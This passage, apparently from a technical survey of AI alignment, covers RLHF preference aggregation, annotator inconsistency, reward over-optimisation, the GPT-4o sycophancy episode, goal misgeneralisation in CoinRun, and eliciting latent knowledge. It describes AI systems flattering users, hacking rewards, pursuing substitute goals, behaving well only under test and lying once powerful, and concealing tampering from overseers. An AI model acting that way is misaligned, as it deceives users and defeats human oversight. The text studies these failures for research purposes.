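The proof uses three replies. Nearly everyone loves the popular reply and gets a little value from the decent one, while a tiny minority wants only the niche reply. Almost every comparison involves the popular reply, and the niche reply beats it slightly more often than the decent reply does, so the niche reply gets a higher reward than the decent one. If the reference model almost never produces the popular reply, the limit prevents training from making it common. That leaves the other two, and the chatbot gives the niche reply, which is useless to nearly everyone.

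This case requires the compared replies to be very different from those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can be this bad when the two match. The two roughly matched for InstructGPT, because most of its comparisons were between outputs of models fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Developers who reuse a public dataset of comparisons, as Rafailov and colleagues say many would like to, are less protected against this case.

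Gölz and colleagues recommend Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a chatbot that no other chatbot within the same limit would beat more than half the time, without fitting a reward. In the three-way example it picks A, with or without C, because most people prefer A to each rival. Its distortion is exactly D in every setting they studied. The method still can't account for how strongly people feel, so it would leave out the Pell Grant too. Developers also have to solve a game between two chatbots, and when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the solution is to choose among the three at random.

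Another repair keeps the reward model but has it predict a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one 25.1% of the time. The version with a range did so 32.1% of the time when they used its average score, but only 13.4% with a score near the bottom of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Scoring replies by the bottom of the range penalises anything contested, which is useful for harmful requests but could also suppress information that one group needs and another dislikes.

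### Do the choices record preferences?

All these methods take each annotator's answer as evidence of something the annotator wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check this before arguing about how to combine the answers. They find three assumptions in the standard method:

1. Each person has a preference about the reply.
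2. The annotation task captures that preference.
3. When annotators disagree, combining their answers recovers the true signal.

Work on disagreement has mostly challenged the assumption about combining answers. Ghafouri and colleagues challenge the other two, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggests they had no opinion to report. Other studies found that people build preferences on the spot, so that "90% survival" and "10% mortality" lead to different choices even though they describe the same outcome. People can also understand the same question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another comforting.

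Ghafouri and colleagues examined two AI training datasets in which people scored replies or prompts from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases where someone gave identical content scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. In PluriHarms, one annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

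These inconsistencies would matter less if they were purely random. Suppose 80% of people prefer X to Y, but 30% of all answers are coin flips. The share choosing X falls to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71%, and the fitted reward difference falls from 1.4 to 0.9. X still has the higher reward, and more data would make the estimate more precise.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the errors lean in one direction. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the others. With only a few annotators per prompt, removing the inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. But the pattern might also arise because anyone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent for that reason alone.

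The evidence is also narrower than the title suggests. The 44 cases are a selection of inconsistent answers, so they can't show how many answers in PRISM are meaningless. Both datasets use numerical ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two concrete replies is sometimes easier, especially when one is clearly better. They don't know whether removing unreliable answers would improve a reward model. Their case is strongest for moral and political questions, where people are least likely to have a settled view and developers most want guidance.

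They recommend asking some annotators the same question again later, rewording questions, and changing the order of the replies. Developers could then discard answers that seem to reflect no preference and fix confusing questions. Repeated questions cost money that could have paid for new comparisons, and they can't reveal when an annotator consistently misunderstands the question.

A forced choice between two replies can also hide that both are acceptable. For example, people might accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed, as the year of Malaysia's independence. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark replies as acceptable or not. Three people judged the three replies to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two replies had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at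 least one reply that most judges accepted.

That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more replies with majority support. The result still shows that people often accept several answers to the same prompt. A reward model could represent this by giving those answers similar scores, but a very small β would still make the answer with the slightly higher score almost certain to be chosen.

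*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes replacing comparisons with interviews. A language model asks people which values should guide a reply in a particular situation, and participants then judge which values are wiser. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive prompts, such as a request for advice about abortion, 89% of participants thought the result was fair. The paper covers only how to collect and reconcile the values, so developers would still need a way to train a model on them.

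### Too much optimisation

Even if everyone agreed and answered carefully, the reward model would still be an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. Training then searches for replies that the reward model scores highly, and it will have overrated some of them. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, wordy and exaggerated replies among the typical results.

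Human judgements are too expensive for measuring this effect precisely, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called its scores the "gold" reward, used the model to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised against the proxies with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

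As optimisation continued, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d · (α − γ · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (α − γ · ln d)

The constants α and γ depend on the reward model. For example, if α = 1 and γ = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 replies. It falls back to its starting value by d = 5.

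Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise with the same spread, and both follow a bell curve, then the gold reward would rise half as much as the proxy and never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must also contribute. One possibility is that strong optimisation reaches unusual replies where the proxy is systematically wrong.

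Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons helped little. The KL penalty is part of the standard objective, but in these experiments it had only the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for the tendency to write longer replies did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

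Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far to optimise with a given amount of data. If true rewards follow a bell curve, the possible gain has an upper limit:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 · ln N) standard deviations above the average.

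Once K exceeds the term containing M, moving further from the reference can't raise the limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising K by only about 0.7. If every reply is relevant to every prompt, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest gold reward each could reach. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation, much more than a straight line did. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M without the square root fit about as well. They haven't tested the formula with human judges or with full training of a chatbot.

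Limiting the distance from the reference model also rules out good replies that the reference model would rarely write. Developers can instead lower the reward where the reward model is uncertain, or cap very high scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to combine the two approaches. A limit on distance doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and an adjusted reward can still fail under strong enough optimisation. Rewards from automatic checkers avoid some of these errors but introduce others, which the section "Whether the trained system pursues its loss or reward" covers.

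### The sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several rewards at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

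For example, suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the thumbs reward makes up 30% of the total, the honest reply leads by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1. At 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2.

More data would not necessarily have helped. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, extra comparisons brought the proxy closer to the gold reward. But if users press thumbs-up for flattery, a reward model trained on more of their clicks would only predict that more accurately. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company as saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

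Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But it judged their reaction partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training, so this check could miss flaws in that training signal. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

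OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users try new versions earlier, and allow concerns about behaviour to block a release even when the measurements look good. These changes slow releases and make them depend more on testers' judgement. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, also acknowledged that one default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Letting users choose among personalities would help accommodate their different preferences, but a user who enjoys flattery could then choose a flattering personality.

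## Why training data leave the learned function undecided

Suppose a program has to answer yes or no to each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs. If a developer labels 1,000 of them, a function that matches every label can still answer the other 24 in any way. So 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, functions fit the data perfectly. All of them have a training loss of zero, so the loss gives no reason to prefer one over another.

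Only one of those functions gives the intended answer on all 24 remaining inputs. On any one of these inputs, half of the functions answer yes and half answer no, so a function picked at random has a 50% chance of being right on that input. The numbers are far larger for real inputs. There are about 10³⁰ possible black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels.

A held-out test helps only if the missing inputs resemble the labelled ones. If the missing inputs share a feature that no labelled input has, as the Saturday-night trips do in the taxi example, the test can't show how the function behaves on them.

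### Equal scores, different functions

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They begin with a standard epidemic model that has two parameters, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β and D individually.

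For example, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3, so they fit the early weeks equally well. With D = 1, about 3% of the population is infected at the epidemic's peak, and with D = 10, about 40% is. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the initial value of D.

Deep networks behave similarly. The researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

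| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies scored almost the same on ordinary images, but the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary images didn't reliably predict its score on distorted ones. Even on ordinary images, two ResNet-50 copies with the same accuracy gave different answers 16% of the time. Scores varied little on images with altered brightness, so the training data determined some kinds of behaviour much better than others.

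These differences between copies distinguish underspecification from another common fault, in which relying on a misleading feature lowers the loss. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped to predict the labels, so the function with the lowest loss had to use them, and every well-trained copy would tend to share the fault. When a dataset is underspecified, a better function may have an equally low loss, and whether training finds it can depend on the seed.

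Which function a network learns can matter to users. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions' scores on the task ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between the gender a version associated with each job and the real share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A company that trained one version could have ended up with a strong gender association or a weak one, and could not have found out which from the standard test.

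Developers can narrow the choice by adding knowledge that the data lack. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) predicted ten-year survival from the records of 68,345 people treated for prostate cancer, mostly using decision trees. In the ordinary model, predicted survival sometimes rose as the cancer stage got worse, with everything else held fixed. A neural network showed the same problem. After surveying five clinicians, the researchers picked nine features, such as age and tumour stage, that should only lower survival, and built this rule into a new model. Both models ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time.

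The rule therefore didn't reduce accuracy, but because the scores were equal, the test provided no evidence for the clinicians' view over the odd curves. That evidence has to come from the clinicians' experience. More data of the same kind didn't settle the question either. As the training sets grew to 8,000 patients, the two models' predictions moved closer together and then stopped converging.

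Disagreement between equally accurate models is a particular problem when people use their outputs as measurements. Suppose one learned thermometer reads 1°C too high on hot days and 1°C too low on cold days, and another does the reverse. Both have a mean squared error of 1, but their readings always differ by 2°C. If a weather station switched from the first to the second, its records would show hot days becoming 2°C cooler and cold days 2°C warmer, even if the climate had not changed.

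In a real example from *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026), two models estimated temperature from overlapping sets of air-quality sensors. On later data, their average errors, calibration and tolerance of noise were similar, but the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. Žliobaitė concludes that the procedure doesn't yield a well-defined measurement, and recommends training several models to see whether they agree.

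This is weaker evidence about deep learning than the ImageNet results, because the models were linear and Žliobaitė deliberately gave them different sensors. An ordinary thermometer could also show which model was more accurate. The advice is most useful when no such instrument exists, though models that agree could still share an error.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, two functions that fit the training data equally well can produce behavior that seems aimed at different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

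In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The levels had different layouts, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising moves, and it became good at the game. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

The reward was correct throughout, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every training level, much as many functions fit the same 1,000 labels. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies.

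The researchers inferred the goal only from behaviour, so "go right" is a hypothesis about what the agent learned. Moving towards the wall would also explain the training results, but further experiments favoured "go right". However, the agent missed the moved coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, suggests that such a small advantage may simply come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The section "Whether the trained system pursues its loss or reward" discusses whether it makes sense to say that the agent has a goal at all.

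Two other games from Langosco and colleagues show how varied these substitutes can be. In one, the agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it then chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered. In the other game, the agent collected keys and got rewards for opening chests with them. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth having. When the ratio was reversed, the agent tended to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

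Examples that separate the possible goals can fix the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere, including places where it had never seen one. In the maze, however, where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

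Training in the new levels can help even without information about rewards there. In *CoinRun*, an agent trained by a different method learned to pursue the coin after further training of this kind in levels where the coin had been moved.

### How many examples are enough?

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is an example. They measured how many distinguishing levels an agent needs.

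Standard training raises the average reward over all levels, so rare levels have little influence. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. An agent that fails all of these but does as well as possible on the rest has an average reward at most 0.01 below the maximum. Training never reaches the exact maximum, and a run that stops within 0.01 of it could produce this agent.

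The researchers' alternative uses regret, which is the amount by which an agent falls short on a level:

regret = best possible expected reward on the level − the agent's expected reward

Minimax regret training tries to minimize the agent's worst regret. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels where the regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs past moved coins, levels with moved coins have high regret, so the adversary supplies more of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that an agent within a small margin of the minimax optimum loses no more than that margin on any mix of the available levels.

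Unlike the worst-group loss, this method doesn't need anyone to define groups in advance, and it doesn't get stuck on impossible levels. Regret on those levels is zero because the agent already gets the best possible reward.

The experiments used three simple maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The table shows roughly how large that share had to be before standard training produced an agent that pursued the intended goal.

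| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Regret-based training mostly worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of the method worked with 1% of such levels, and some worked with less. The best version worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

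In that version, a separate algorithm calculated the best possible reward on each level, but developers would rarely have such an algorithm. A more realistic version instead used the highest reward the agent had achieved on the level. This estimate failed in the game with keys and chests. Chests are rare in its distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom achieved a high reward there by luck. The estimated regret therefore stayed low, and the adversary did not select the levels the agent most needed. With this estimate, one regret-based method did worse than standard training.

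An adversary also can't replay levels that never occur, so when the training set contained no distinguishing levels, regret-based training worked only if the adversary could create some by editing other levels. Developers don't need to know the substitute goal to use the method, but they do need a correct reward on the distinguishing levels. A game can provide that reward by checking whether a mouse has reached the cheese. The section "When the labeller cannot check the answer" covers harder cases, including a theorem about ambiguous training environments.

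### Can finite evidence confirm an intended function?

Philosophers discussed a general form of this problem long before deep learning. In 1955, Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first observed before some future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two incompatible predictions about emeralds first observed after that date. Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, described a similar puzzle about arithmetic. "Quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added smaller numbers, all their past answers fit both rules, but for 68 and 57, "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5.

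Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, applies these puzzles to AI. In his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The results of every test before that date fit both functions. The date has now passed, but the same argument works with a later one.

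Arvan argues that a language model can face an unlimited number of situations, but researchers can observe it in only some of them. For any function that behaves well, infinitely many others match it in every observed situation and behave badly somewhere else. Examining the network's internals doesn't help, in Arvan's view, because that evidence also comes from a limited set of conditions. Arvan concludes that no evidence can reliably show that a model has learned an aligned function, and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

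Arvan is right that evidence which fits two functions equally can't favour either. The step from there to a claim about probability is much weaker, because infinitely many functions can share a very small total probability. If the function that turns bad after one year has a probability of 0.5%, the one that turns bad after two years has 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, the probabilities add up to only 1%. By the same reasoning, gravity would be almost certain to fail, since there are infinitely many dates on which it might stop.

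Kripke's puzzle is also less serious for a program. Perhaps nothing in a person's past settles whether they meant "plus" or "quus", but a network's weights determine its output probabilities for every input. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on a new input and see the output. The remaining practical difficulty is that nobody can try every input, so a researcher who calls a model truthful is generalising from the inputs someone has tried.

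Arvan has a better reason to worry about language models than about gravity. A model that can reason strategically might behave well because it recognises a test, and then behave differently when it has power. This change wouldn't be arbitrary, unlike one on a particular midnight. The argument depends on what training tends to produce rather than on counting functions, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

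Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, with policing and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. This faces the same objection as testing, because evidence that an AI responds to deterrence today is compatible with a learned function that makes it stop responding tomorrow.

### Which fitting functions training reaches

Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to reach some of the functions that fit the training data rather than others. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a function chosen at random from all those that match the training labels would get about 0.1% of new images right. ResNet-50 gets 75.9% right, and the difference comes from inductive bias.

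One simple model of an inductive bias halves a rule's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Under this model, "tell the truth" is more probable than "tell the truth until some date, then lie", even when all possible dates are counted together. Specifying one of about a million dates takes 20 bits, which makes each dated rule about a million times less probable. There are about a million such rules, so adding up their probabilities cancels that reduction. But the words that introduce the switch and the lying also take bits. If they take ten, all the dated rules together are still about 1,000 times less probable than plain truth-telling.

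Real networks don't follow this formula, but it shows how a bias can favour one rule over another when the data can't distinguish them. Good behaviour in tests doesn't change the ratio of 1,000 to 1, because every rule whose date hasn't arrived predicts the same behaviour. The confidence comes from the bias, so it is only as justified as the assumptions about the bias.

Goodman anticipated the reply that "green" is simpler than "grue". In a language whose basic color words are "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", the definition of "green" has to mention a date, so what counts as simple depends on the language. For a network, it depends on the architecture and how developers encode the inputs. Researchers can therefore study what is simple for a given network by experiment, but the answer may not match what seems simple to people.

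A simple function also need not be the intended one. For example, going right is probably easier to learn than recognising a coin and finding a way to it. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation depends mostly on inductive bias, because the other conditions they give for it, varied training and a substitute goal that usually works, are common in practice. They expect agents to learn substitute goals that use simpler features or provide rewards more often than the intended goal does. Their example from nature is humans, who evolved under selection for having descendants but mostly care about things like food and love, which usually led to descendants in the past.

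### When a simpler, worse solution wins

In CoinRun, both goals fitted the training levels perfectly. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that training can produce a simple solution even when another fits the data slightly better. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can give the same function.

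The theory doesn't follow gradient descent. It starts with a spread of possible weights and uses Bayes' rule to make those that fit the data more probable. A solution, in this picture, is a region of similar weights around a low point of the loss. The probability of the region depends on how well its weights fit and on how much room there is for weights that fit about that well. With many examples, the comparison comes down to a score, and the region with the lower score is more probable:

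score = n × loss + λ × ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, and the loss is the average log loss per example at the low point. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. It is lower for solutions in broad basins, where varying the weights has little effect on the loss.

A single weight shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose the loss rises by w² when the weight is a distance w from its best value. Adding up the probability over all values of w gives:

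∫ e^(−n·w²) dw = √(π/n)

The negative logarithm of this is ½ · ln n plus a constant. Each weight that needs a precise value therefore adds ½ to λ, while a weight that has no effect adds nothing. In this simple case, a difference of 10 in λ corresponds to 20 more weights that need precise values.

For example, a shortcut might have a loss 0.001 higher than the intended solution's and a λ 10 lower. The table shows how much the higher loss adds to the shortcut's score and how much the higher λ adds to the intended solution's score.

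| Training examples | Shortcut's penalty for fit (0.001 × n) | Intended solution's penalty for complexity (10 × ln n) | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Shortcut |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115 | Shortcut |
| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | Intended solution |

The shortcut is more probable below about 117,000 examples, even though the intended solution always has the lower loss. If the loss gap were 0.0001, the intended solution would become more probable at about 1.4 million examples. These figures are approximate because the score leaves out smaller terms.

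The loss gap is small when the shortcut rarely fails on the training examples. If it fails on one example in 1,000, and each failure adds 1 nat of log loss, the average gap is 0.001 nats. The shortcut then fails on about 117 of the 117,000 examples. If it never fails in training, the gap is zero, and more examples of the same kind only increase the shortcut's advantage. That would fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour, although the formula applies to log loss on a fixed set of examples and not to a game.

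This argument assumes that training chooses weights roughly as Bayes' rule would. Gradient descent follows a path from one starting point, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that it need not end at the most probable weights. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small networks built like language models learned to solve linear regression problems. During training, the networks first approached a solution with a low estimated λ and later moved to one with a higher λ. The theory predicts a similar shift as the number of examples grows.

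In that experiment, however, a preference for simplicity helped, because the simpler solution worked on new problems and the more complex one had memorised the training problems. Longer training moved the networks away from the simpler solution. The theory therefore doesn't show whether a bias towards simplicity favours or opposes what people want.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect the bias toward simpler solutions to be a hindrance when the aim is to follow human values. Those values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, while a rough strategy that satisfies most training examples could need far fewer precise weights. One reply is that a language model has already learned a great deal about human values from its pretraining text, so acting on them might take few further changes. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues agree that fine-tuning is surprisingly good at turning text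 predictors into assistants, but they point to research in which a little more training easily undid the safety training, which suggests that its changes were shallow. Fine-tuning can also bring unexpected traits, as "What training data teach beyond their labels" describes.

Researchers can estimate λ for a trained network, but if training never found the solution they wanted, they can't get that solution's λ this way. Without it, they can't use the formula to calculate how many more examples they would need.

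## When the labeller cannot check the answer

Adding examples that separate the possible goals worked in CoinRun, but developers can do this only if someone or something can check the answers. Checking may be impossible when a model judges a case better than the people who label it.

Suppose engineers label 1,000 programs as correct or faulty. 100 of the programs contain a subtle fault that the engineers always miss, but that a model trained on a lot of code could spot. The table compares two functions the model might learn.

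| Training data | Error of "report what is true" | Error of "report what the labeller would say" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 programs | 10% | 0% |
| The 900 programs with correct labels | 0% | 0% |

On the full dataset, the loss favours predicting the engineers' labels over predicting whether a program is faulty. Removing the wrong labels gives both functions equal loss, so inductive bias determines which one the model learns. The two functions still give opposite answers on any new program with a subtle fault. A developer who can't identify the wrong labels could drop every program that the engineers find difficult, but that also removes the examples that could distinguish the functions.

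Occasional random label errors matter less, as they do in preference data, because the most likely label is still the true one. The same can hold for predictable errors. If engineers miss 30% of some recognisable kind of fault, the most likely label for a program with that fault is still "faulty". If they miss 70%, the most likely label is "correct", and a model that predicts the engineers' labels will pass the faulty program. With two possible answers, the functions give different answers only where the model can recognise cases that labellers get wrong more often than right.

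### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the security equipment that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a video of the room and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out the plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they would approve.

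Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond. The predicted video would look fine, but to predict it correctly, the predictor's calculations would have to include information about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge, and the problem is to train the system to report it. They don't want to depend on extra cameras, which might help, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every camera.

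Their starting proposal adds a second output to the predictor, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The translator finds the point where the diamond is and picks the matching description.
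- **The human simulator** takes the plan and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

When a plan involves hidden tampering, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. The two reporters have the same loss if people label every training situation correctly, but the human simulator has the lower loss if they mislabel some.

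Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already contains the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. They don't rely on this, because they want a method that works even in the worst case. In their research, a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for any situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. A method that fails in such a situation might still work most of the time.

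### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expresses the problem mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with arrows showing what affects what and separate nodes for an agent's decisions and its score. In the paper's main example, an AI weather reporter receives a question and a report of temperature, rainfall and wind measurements, and chooses an answer. Sunshine affects the measurements, but the report doesn't record it.

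A variable is observable for an agent if it feeds directly into the agent's decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one agent and observable for another. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. This problem concerns the variables that are latent for the developers, because their feedback can't depend directly on those. They can check an answer about temperature against the report, but they can't check one about sunshine.

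Friedl and colleagues also separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when he repeats one of their mistakes. The two properties coincide for agents that are capable enough and whose observations determine the answer, so rewarding true answers encourages honesty wherever developers can check the truth.

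Proper losses such as log loss have a similar limit, because they can't be computed unless somebody records the outcome. Eliciting latent knowledge requires training that produces honest answers even when nobody will ever score them.

The theorem depends on a definition of ambiguity. Let U and V be two objectives, each of which gives a score to the agent's answers:

*A training environment is ambiguous between U and V if, under every distribution used in training, the policies that maximise U are exactly the policies that maximise V.*

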